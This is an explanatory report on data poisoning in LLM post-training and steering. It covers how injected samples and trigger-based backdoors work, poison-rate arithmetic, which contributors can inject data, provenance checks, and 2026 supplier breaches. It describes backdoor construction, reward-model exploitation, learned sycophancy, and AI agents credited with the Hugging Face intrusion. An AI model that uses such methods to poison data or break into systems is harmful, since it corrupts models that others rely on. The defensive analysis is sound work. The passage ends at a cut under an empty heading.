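# Injected Data in Fine-Tuning and Steering Pipelines: Who Can Contribute It and How Provenance Checks Could Catch It

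## What data do fine-tuning and steering use, and what is an injected sample?

A large language model predicts the next piece of text, or token, from the text that precedes it. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web. This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. To get those behaviours, developers train it further on much smaller datasets of example answers and judgments about answers, in stages together called post-training. Some developers also use steering, which adjusts the finished model while it runs and requires an even smaller dataset.

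Much of this material comes from contractors, data vendors, public dataset hosts, ordinary users and other models rather than the developer's staff. A contributor is any person, company, account or program whose output enters a dataset. An injected sample is a training or steering example that someone adds to a dataset, or alters there, to change the resulting model's behaviour. Security researchers usually call this practice data poisoning.

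### From base model to steered model

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is useful to follow because the institute published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,152,112 prompts for supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version and 259,922 for its preference training. The table below shows shorter rows of the same kinds from smaller experiments. The first two rows come from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which put several models through these stages to study injected samples. The steering row comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). All three rows are clean and paraphrased.

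| Dataset | Prompt | What stands beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request for a plan for a terrorist attack | One answer: an apology and a refusal |
| Preference | Why won't a lot of people take the COVID-19 vaccine? | Chosen: some people think it could have unintended side effects. Rejected: too little information to speculate, since the vaccines have proved safe |
| Steering | Do you consent to a change that would make you speak in more slang? | With the trait: (A), yes. Without the trait: (B), no |

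Fine-tuning starts with a model that only completes text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completes the same prompt with two sentences, one giving Bush's name and the other the dates of his two terms.

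Most of that difference in format comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. As in pretraining, the objective is to make each token more probable given the text before it, which here is the prompt and the answer so far. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, training lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. This objective doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so if someone replaces the refusal in the table with a compliant answer, training makes compliance more probable.

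Each row of preference-training data is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The vaccine row came from HH-RLHF, a public collection from the AI company Anthropic. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes each HH-RLHF example as a conversation that ends in two candidate replies, one chosen and one rejected.

Developers can use such pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a separate model that learns from the pairs to score answers. It gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is taken to depend only on the difference between the two numbers. As Lambert derives it, the loss for one pair is

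$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only the differences between scores matter. If the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points above the worse one, the correct label gives a loss of about 0.13 with a slope of about 0.12. The slope sets how strongly the pair moves the scores. Swapping the label raises the loss to 2.13 and the slope to 0.88, about seven times as steep. A wrong label therefore moves the scores most where the reward model has already learned the right order, although correct labels on similar pairs counteract it.

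In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the newer method, does not use a separate reward model. It takes the ratio of each answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under the SFT model, and raises that ratio for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with the logarithm of the ratio in place of the score.

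Many current recipes run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes all three techniques. Olmo 3 follows this order, and its last stage rewards the model mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Sanderson and colleagues argue that when one trusted developer runs this kind of training, corrupted preference labels cannot enter because the training uses no preference labels, though someone still has to supply the tasks and answer keys.

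Steering leaves the model's weights as they are. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at that point. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to those numbers to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The vector comes from a steering dataset, a set of contrasting texts with and without a trait. From the steering row in the table, where the trait is willingness to accept changes, Panickssery and colleagues form two inputs: the question followed by (A), and the question followed by (B). They record the activations at the answer letter for every such pair. For $n$ pairs, with $a_i^{+}$ the activation for the text with the trait and $a_i^{-}$ for the text without it, the steering vector is

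$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{-}.$$

This is the mean activation of texts with the trait minus the mean activation of texts without it. Panickssery and colleagues write it as the average of the differences within pairs. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes that the two are equivalent when the pairs match and carry equal weight. Because the two texts in a pair share a question, most of what is unrelated to the trait cancels out. At run time the developer replaces each activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In one demonstration, the user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 7B called this a great idea when a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was added, and declined to recommend the diet when the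 vector was subtracted.

Steering datasets are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used 800 pairs per behaviour to compute steering vectors for models that included a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. Each pair therefore had a fixed weight of 1/800 in its vector. A pair used in SFT or preference training has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on what the model has already learned.

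### Errors, degradation, shifts and backdoors

Bad samples differ in why they are there and in what they do to the model. Some are accidents, as when an annotator clicks the wrong answer or a script that generates examples produces nonsense. Anderson and colleagues regard the script error as a real possibility for steering data, since programs write much of it. An accidental error is not an injected sample under the definition above, but it may look identical to one. In the vaccine example, a reasonable annotator could well have preferred the rejected reply. If the labels were swapped, nobody could tell from that row alone whether the cause was a slip, a difference of opinion or an attack.

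General degradation means that the model gets worse overall. A saboteur might want this, but a contributor who labels at random to finish faster would also tend to cause it. Ordinary benchmarks may at least detect it.

A shift in behaviour on all inputs is harder to notice, because the model may still perform well while one tendency changes. This happened in Olmo 3 without an attacker. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the 7B model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object in eleven different wordings. The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. The preference data contain no overt example of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs are conversations of more than one turn, and a search among those found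 11 in which the user corrects a fact, but none in which the model gives up a correct answer.

The cause was half of the pairs, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen answers and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the model trained with DPO learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the rate of giving in was 35%. When they reversed the labels without changing any text, the rate fell to 0.6%.

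A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, which may be an ordinary phrase. Sanderson and colleagues appended a fixed sentence to some prompts in the SFT data and paired those prompts with harmful answers. In the preference data, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels wherever the sentence appeared. A tester who does not know the trigger sees normal behaviour, so good results on ordinary test prompts are weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

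### Counts, rates and denominators

The usual measure of success for an attack is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor the test prompts carry the trigger:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{test}}}\big[\pi(T(x)) \in B\big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger added, $\pi(T(x))$ the model's answer, and $B$ the set of behaviours that the attacker wants. Sanderson and colleagues used harmful questions held back from training and judged the answers by hand. They ran the questions without the trigger as well, because a high rate in both conditions would mean a general loss of safety and not a backdoor.

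The size of an attack can be given as a poison count, which is the number of injected samples, or as a poison rate, which is their share of a stated dataset. The rate depends on which dataset is used. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the SFT data gave an attack success rate above 90% before any preference training. Only 4,500 of the 24,500 SFT examples are refusals, so 2% of them is 90 samples, or about 0.37% of the full SFT dataset. A 2% rate over the full dataset would be 490 samples.

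The same problem affects the comparison of ways to split a "total budget" of 1.5%. One option is 0.5% at the SFT stage and 1% at the DPO stage. The 0.5% is a share of the refusal examples, about 22 samples, while the 1% is a share of the preference pairs. Their sum is a convenient label for an experimental condition, but it isn't a share of any single set of samples.

The percentage of samples that are injected depends on which total they are compared with. By Olmo 3's published totals, a hypothetical 100 injected samples would make up 0.005% of all its SFT prompts, but 1.4% of the 7,132 that came from OpenAssistant. The 1.4% figure is the relevant one for an auditor who examines OpenAssistant by itself, while 0.005% applies to the training run. Neither percentage measures how many samples it takes to change a model, which has to be found by experiment.

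### Three separate checks

People who ask whether a dataset is safe to train on may mean any of three things. One is whether the file is unchanged. A developer can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one character does. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as the version the publisher hashed, so it can't reveal a sample that was injected before then.

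Whether a sample's origin is known depends on its provenance record, which is a record of who made the sample, when, from what source, and what was done to it afterwards. This record can be complete and accurate even when the person it identifies is the attacker.

Content inspection judges whether a sample is harmless by its text or its effect on a model, not by its origin. The Olmo 3 preference data pass the first two checks about as well as any dataset can, because both the file and the recipe that produced it are public. The data still more than doubled the rate at which the model gave up correct answers. Inspecting single samples did not help much either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had singled out, but this had only a weak effect on sycophancy. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

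Knowing the data's origin helped with diagnosis. The developers of Olmo 3 had recorded which models wrote the answers, so Blank and colleagues could measure those models' sycophancy and connect it with the student's. They could not do the same for Tülu 3's original preference data, because the published data do not specify which model wrote each response.

In a made-up case, a developer buys 100,000 preference pairs from a vendor, which collected 50 from each of 2,000 contributors. Two of the contributors are hostile, and all 50 pairs from each are injected samples. The poison count is 100, and the poison rate is 0.1% across the dataset and 100% among the pairs from those two contributors. If only 2,000 pairs in the dataset concern dangerous requests, and all the injected ones are among them, the rate within that topic is 5%.

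The vendor computes a hash after the last pair comes in, and the developer's copy matches it, so the file has not changed since then. The provenance record correctly lists an account and a time for every pair. But the 100 pairs are still in the file. The two accounts may even belong to one person, which a list of account names would not show.

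## Who can contribute data, and what does each contributor control?

Contributors to a dataset control different parts of it. A rater who compares two finished answers controls only the label. Someone who writes both the prompt and the answer can put a trigger in the prompt and the attacker's chosen behaviour in the answer. Other contributors control the code that grades a model's work, or metadata such as the recorded author and date.

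Developers and workers have described some of these routes into training, while others can only be inferred from how a service operates. The existence of a route is not evidence that anyone has used it to inject samples.

### Crowdworkers and expert contractors

Google gets some of the people who rate its Gemini models' answers from an outside company, GlobalLogic. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's interviews with these raters. One described receiving a prompt, written by a user or generated by a model, with two sample responses. Another had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. At that pace, a rater could complete 160 tasks in a 40-hour week. She also came to doubt the quality of her own work. A deliberately wrong label is harder to notice when honest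 raters are rushing and making mistakes.

Expert contractors have more control. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows Katya (a pseudonym), who worked for Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, the ideal answer to each question, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours, so one person might finish ten or twenty a week. Other workers then reviewed the results.

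Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer, but she never learned whose model she was training, and managers spoke only of "the client". This secrecy makes it harder for a contributor to target a particular developer, but no harder to inject samples into whichever model is trained on the data. In her next job she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Each conversation she rated had at least two outside contributors, the user who wrote the prompts and the contractor who judged the replies.

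*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the different ways two projects from 2022 chose annotators. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers compared candidates' judgments with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They also graded the candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. Anthropic's team selected people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a model. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a small number whose data were very poor.

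Agreement tests are better at catching carelessness than injection. An annotator who reversed 2 labels in every 100 would lower their agreement rate by at most 2 percentage points. A test given at hiring also can't detect an annotator who starts mislabeling later.

Having a second annotator label each sample would catch more bad labels, but it may not improve the model enough to justify the cost. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each preference pair. A reward model trained only on pairs with unanimous labels picked the better answer in 70.86% of unanimous test pairs. Training on all the pairs, with one annotator's label chosen at random for each, gave 70.96%. A second type of reward model gained less than half a percentage point from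 training only on unanimous pairs. Single labels therefore gave about the same accuracy, but a developer who uses them has no other annotator's label to compare with a hostile one.

### Vendors, subcontractors and shared accounts

A data vendor controls more than any of its workers does. It recruits them, passes on the instructions, decides which samples to deliver and fills in the metadata. It can also alter samples after the workers submit them.

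Neither the developer nor the worker can easily see the whole supply chain. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that the Dutch research organisation SOMO identified at least 30 platforms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Workers often do not know the final client and must sign agreements not to discuss the work. SOMO also cites a count of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling.

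The workforce is large too. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the company claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. In Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*, Glenn Danas, a lawyer for such workers, estimates that hundreds of thousands of people do similar work worldwide.

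A vendor's own quality checks can fail badly. Futurism, citing a report by Inc. magazine, describes "Bulba Experts", a programme in which Scale AI was supposed to provide Google with work by specialists. According to internal documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid. The contributors presumably wanted easy money and weren't trying to sabotage the data, but a review process that lets gibberish through is unlikely to stop a fluent injected sample. The model-generated work also creates a provenance problem, because the record would name a person who didn't write it.

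The record is also wrong when one person works through another's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates this practice at Outlier, a Scale AI platform that collects contributors' identity documents, phone numbers and tax details. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, sellers offer verified accounts, and account holders in richer countries look for people to do the work for a share of the pay. A worker in Kenya showed the reporters a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another claimed to manage a team of workers and said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

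There is clearly a market in these accounts, but how many are used for real work is much less clear. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake training accounts, about 40 of which have since been removed. It also cites internal records of Scale AI's efforts against this fraud. The reporters paid $100 for an account they never received, and otherwise relied on offers, claims and screenshots. Buyers usually want higher pay, but if a vendor sent the same preference pair to three accounts under one manager, their agreement would be worthless as a check.

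Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and uses behavioural signals to detect fraud. Such checks may conflict with privacy law. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the campaign group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 about identity checks and screen monitoring at Outlier. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and no regulator has found wrongdoing. Outsiders can also break into a vendor's systems, as in the hack that Mercor disclosed in March 2026 (Futurism, *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*).

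### Authors and maintainers of public datasets

A public dataset's author controls its size, prompts, answers, labels and documentation, and a maintainer can change any of these after release. A developer may know the author only by an account name on a hosting site, and nobody has to review the samples before the developer downloads them.

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 101,000 samples from three public datasets, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA. A developer who uses a public dataset depends on its contributors as well as its maintainer. ShareGPT, for example, consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Diao and colleagues cleaned the data before training to reduce harmful or unsafe instructions. This could remove an openly dangerous request, but not an injected sample that looks harmless.

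### Users of a deployed model

A chatbot's users can contribute their conversations and their ratings. Whether a developer trains on either depends on its data policy and often on the user's settings. OpenAI has trained on ratings. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) cites the company's account of how feedback on false ChatGPT answers, along with other labelled comparisons, helped train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts.

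Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about the feedback they had submitted. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were the most common form, used by 76.0%. Another 62.9% had said whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the first, and 29.0% had written comments. The sample isn't representative, since they recruited people through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site, but the responses show what kinds of feedback the interface allowed. Users had to prompt the model before giving feedback and could not change their feedback afterwards. By May 2024, users also sometimes saw two answers and could choose the better one, which produces a preference pair directly.

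Users' conversations with Meta's chat characters, which users create themselves, supply prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. Before selecting prompts, Meta's pipeline filters for privacy and safety and removes near-duplicates. It also limits any one character to 3% of the selected conversations. Nie and colleagues introduced this limit to keep popular characters from dominating. Because it applies to characters rather than people, a user with several characters or accounts could contribute more than 3%.

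The pipeline also removes identifying details before annotation and training. This protects users, but samples can later be grouped by contributor only if the pipeline keeps at least a pseudonymous account label.

Text from a conversation can influence the model even without a rating. Nie and colleagues tried to stop the model from overusing emojis by deleting them all from the text that the reward model scored. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Those turns include both the user's messages and the model's own replies, so the experiment does not isolate the user's influence.

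Meta's team was more cautious with ratings. It trained small models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up, continue the conversation within ten minutes, or react in some other way. Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because they found several biases:

- Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question but a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions.
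- Many thumbs-up ratings came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor could therefore score a response by recognising the activity, without judging its quality.
- The predictor gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

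A failed release added to their caution. The reward model rated version 12 of the chat model above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal traffic. When Meta tested version 12 with real users, one measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Reinforcement learning tends to amplify any bias in the reward model's scores, and Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors.

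Meta's team therefore used the thumbs-up and continuation predictions only as additional scores in rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and the best-scoring one goes into the SFT data if its score is high enough. A user's rating can help determine which model-written answer is chosen, but it can't add new text. All of these problems came from honest ratings, and the team was not testing for an attack.

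### Customers of fine-tuning services

Some AI companies let customers upload prompts and answers, then fine-tune a copy of a model on them. The customer controls every sample in the file, up to the service's size limit, so a hostile customer could poison 100% of the samples. The company normally knows who pays for the account and can screen the file before training.

The resulting model usually serves only that customer, so the upload does not change the model everyone else uses. The people at risk are users of the customer's product. An honest customer can also be a victim if the file includes samples from a vendor or a public dataset.

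### Models that write training data

Language models can supply every part of a sample. In each training round of Diao and colleagues' project, one model took 5,000 starting prompts and wrote five adversarial prompts from each. A second model, the one they wanted to make safer, answered every adversarial prompt five times. A third model, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The researchers selected 2,000 pairs from the resulting 125,000 labelled entries to train the second model.

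People still influenced the start of the process. Each of the 5,000 starting prompts contained three examples from a dataset of about 16,000 entries, collected partly through crowdsourcing platforms. That made 15,000 examples in total, and each prompt led to 25 generated entries. On average, each original entry therefore helped prompt about 23 generated ones per round. A single injected entry could spread this way, although the numbers don't show whether the generated text would inherit anything harmful from it.

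Whoever trained or instructs the generating model also contributes indirectly, because that model can pass on its own tendencies, as happened with Olmo 3's sycophancy. A provenance record should therefore identify the exact model and include the instructions it received. The model's name alone wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with it.

### Suppliers of environments and graders

In reinforcement learning, a developer can train a model using an environment, which consists of a task, the files or tools needed to do it, and a grader that scores the result. For a coding task, the grader might run the model's program and check the output. The environment's supplier controls the task and the scoring code, while the model in training writes the answers.

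Many professional tasks have no such automatic test. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed standards for good work. Katya's criteria are an example. Contractors' influence over grading standards is therefore well documented. A supplier of ready-made environments could also hide something in the grading code, but this is an inference from what such suppliers deliver.

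Unlike a bad SFT sample, a bad grader affects every attempt at a task. If the model tries one task 64 times during training, a single faulty rule can give 64 wrong scores, but a count of injected samples would record only one altered task. A reviewer who reads the task description but not the scoring code could miss the problem. Written criteria are easier to read than code, but someone still has to test which answers score well under them.

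### Insiders

A developer's own staff also contribute data. At Meta, user-experience researchers and content specialists talked to each new model through an internal interface and gave feedback on it. Other staff decide which samples a filter removes and what score an answer needs to enter the SFT data. A small change to the filter or the score threshold could alter the dataset without adding any samples.

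Some employees can presumably also edit stored datasets directly. They are easier to hold responsible than anonymous users because the company knows who they are. But someone who can edit both the data and its provenance record could make the two match, unless a colleague reviews the change or the system keeps a log the editor can't alter.

### People who share steering data and vectors

Steering needs so few examples that a developer may reuse someone else's. Whoever writes a shared steering dataset controls both texts in every pair and decides which one has the trait. For a given model and method, those choices completely determine the steering vector.

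Someone who shares a ready-made vector has the same control, but the vector itself is only a list of numbers. The recipient can test its effects but cannot read the samples used to make it unless the contributor publishes them too. In both cases, the recipient may know the contributor only by an account name. This risk is an inference from how steering works.

### The contributors compared

In the table, "documented" means a developer, worker or journalist has described the route into training, and "inferred" means the route follows from the contributor's position. The volumes for raters and expert contractors assume a full-time week at the pace described above.

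| Contributor | What they control | Volume | Is their identity known? | Who reviews the work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker who rates answers | Label | About 160 tasks a week | To the vendor, unless someone else uses the account | Vendor or developer, often by sampling or agreement | Documented |
| Expert contractor | Prompt, answer and grading criteria | Perhaps 10 to 20 tasks a week | To the vendor, often after ID or background checks | Other contractors, then the developer | Documented |
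| Vendor or subcontractor | Choice of workers and samples; metadata | Whole deliveries | Vendor yes, subcontractors not always | Developer | Delivery documented; alteration inferred |
| Public dataset author or maintainer | Prompt, answer, label and metadata | Whole dataset | Sometimes only an account name | Whoever downloads it | Documented |
| User of a deployed model | Prompt and rating | Many conversations, of which few may be selected | To the provider, as an account | Automatic filters, sometimes annotators | Documented |
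| Fine-tuning customer | Prompt, answer and any labels | Whole dataset | To the provider, as a paying account | Provider's screening | Built into the service |
| Model that writes data | Prompt, answer or label | 125,000 entries per round in one project | If the developer records the model and version | Other models, sometimes people | Documented |
| Writer of grading criteria | Scores for all attempts at a task | One set of criteria per task | To the vendor | Other contractors, then the developer | Documented |
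| Environment supplier | Task and grading code | Every attempt at every task supplied | As a company | Developer | Inferred |
| Insider | Potentially everything, including filters and records | Up to the whole dataset | Yes | Colleagues, if changes need approval | Feedback documented; tampering inferred |
| Sharer of steering data or vectors | Both texts and the trait label, or the finished vector | All of the vector | Sometimes only an account name | Whoever uses it | Inferred |

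## What have real incidents at data suppliers and dataset hosts shown?

In 2026, intruders got into a company that sells training data and into a major host of public datasets. An intruder may copy data, run code on the victim's machines, or change samples that developers will later train on. Copying requires only read access, while injecting a sample requires write access, and an intruder may have one without the other. Press reports can blur this distinction. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) refers to a "poisoned" library, which means that hackers put malware in a piece of software and doesn't imply that they touched any training data.

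### The software behind the Mercor breach

Mercor, the vendor that Katya worked for, traced its breach to LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site that programmers install software from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched machines for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated the project's own.

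In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how they think the attackers got in. LiteLLM ran a security scanner called Trivy on its code before each release but had not pinned it to a known version, so the release system installed a compromised one. The scanner ran in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing new versions. With those passwords, the attackers could upload directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so anyone who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

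Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably right, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and counts the downloads. The download count also makes 40 minutes hard to believe. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, which comes to 68,000 installs in 40 minutes and about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads are well above the first total and 46% of the second.

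According to PyPI, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems, because the malicious versions were not deleted until then. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to suppress the warning. By 13:03, the owner's account had closed the public discussion as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding it with spam.

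### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Mercor told reporters between late March and 1 April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Fortune, 2026). It also said that it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were investigating. "Thousands" is plausible, because the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

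Mercor's statement did not specify what the intruders took. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data, and Mercor did not immediately answer questions about this, according to Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. A larger claim appears in BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, which describes an auction listing for 4 terabytes:

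- 939 gigabytes of source code
- a 211-gigabyte database of users, with their CVs and personal data
- 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and identity documents

The parts add up to the advertised total, but their only source is the criminal group trying to sell the data. The evidence that the group took at least some data is stronger. TechCrunch reviewed a sample that, according to Futurism, referred to Slack data and included videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. How Lapsus$ got this material is less clear, since investigators linked the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the connection between the two groups is unknown.

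Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The lawsuits allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots. Mercor disputes the claims.

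WIRED first reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. A Meta spokesperson later confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that the work was paused and that the company was investigating. In July, the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated. It said the breach did not affect its users' data, and Benzinga reports that it was also reviewing the status of its proprietary datasets.

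In Futurism's view, the customers' biggest worry was theft, because rivals could learn how they train their models. To find out whether anyone had altered samples, a customer would have to compare its deliveries with copies from before the intrusion or with what the workers originally submitted. Pausing the work prevents new deliveries but does nothing about data the customer already has.

No statement that these outlets quote from Mercor, its customers or the attackers mentions altered training data. This type of attack could still have allowed tampering, because cloud keys and database passwords often let their holder change files as well as read them. Mercor has not said publicly what access any stolen credentials gave.

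### The second LiteLLM compromise

On 21 October 2026, an attacker released another malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. Nothing published so far connects this attack to Mercor. Help Net Security reports that the version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, or 104 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, rounds this to about two hours. Ready-to-run copies on another service stayed up until 14:20. LiteLLM's own notice gives the start as "4:00 AM PST", which is 12:00 UTC, 21 minutes after the package became available. LiteLLM probably meant Pacific daylight time, which California uses in October, and that would make the start 11:00 UTC.

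LiteLLM at first suspected that the cause was a recently patched vulnerability. In its full analysis, published on 23 October, it instead blamed a configuration file that it had accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM removed the file but never cancelled the key, and in October the attacker used it to take control of all the project's code repositories.

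In March the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release system, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that in October the system itself "built, signed and published" the malware. A valid signature therefore gave users no warning. LiteLLM initially reported that the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. It later corrected parts of that report, so these details may be wrong. If they are right, the attacker got past a colleague's approval and a log of changes, two safeguards that a data supplier would also rely on against a dishonest insider.

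The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be smaller, because automated systems may install the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. Wiz recognised this as a common fraud in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners to pay. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

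### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, suffered an intrusion in July 2026 that began with a malicious dataset. Datasets can come with code, for example to unpack their files or convert them to another format. Hugging Face's processing system ran code supplied with this one, which gave the intruders access to the company's systems. OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own AI agents.

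This dataset was dangerous as software, even if nobody trained a model on it, and reading its samples as training examples might have revealed nothing. A typical injected sample, by contrast, contains no executable code and does nothing until a developer trains on it. A host that runs every upload in an isolated environment could therefore protect its own machines and still pass injected samples on to everyone who downloads them.

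Hugging Face reported finding no evidence that anyone had tampered with public datasets. How reassuring this is depends on how complete its logs were and whether it could compare the datasets with earlier copies.

| Incident | Was data stolen? | Did malicious code run? | Was training content altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, from users' machines | Yes | Not reported |
| Mercor, disclosed in spring 2026 | Very likely; the amount is unverified | Yes, through LiteLLM | Not reported; Mercor's quoted statements do not address it |
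| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intruders gained access, which alone does not prove theft | Yes, supplied with a dataset | The host reported no evidence of it in public datasets |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes, login credentials | Yes | Not reported |

### Why write access at a supplier would matter

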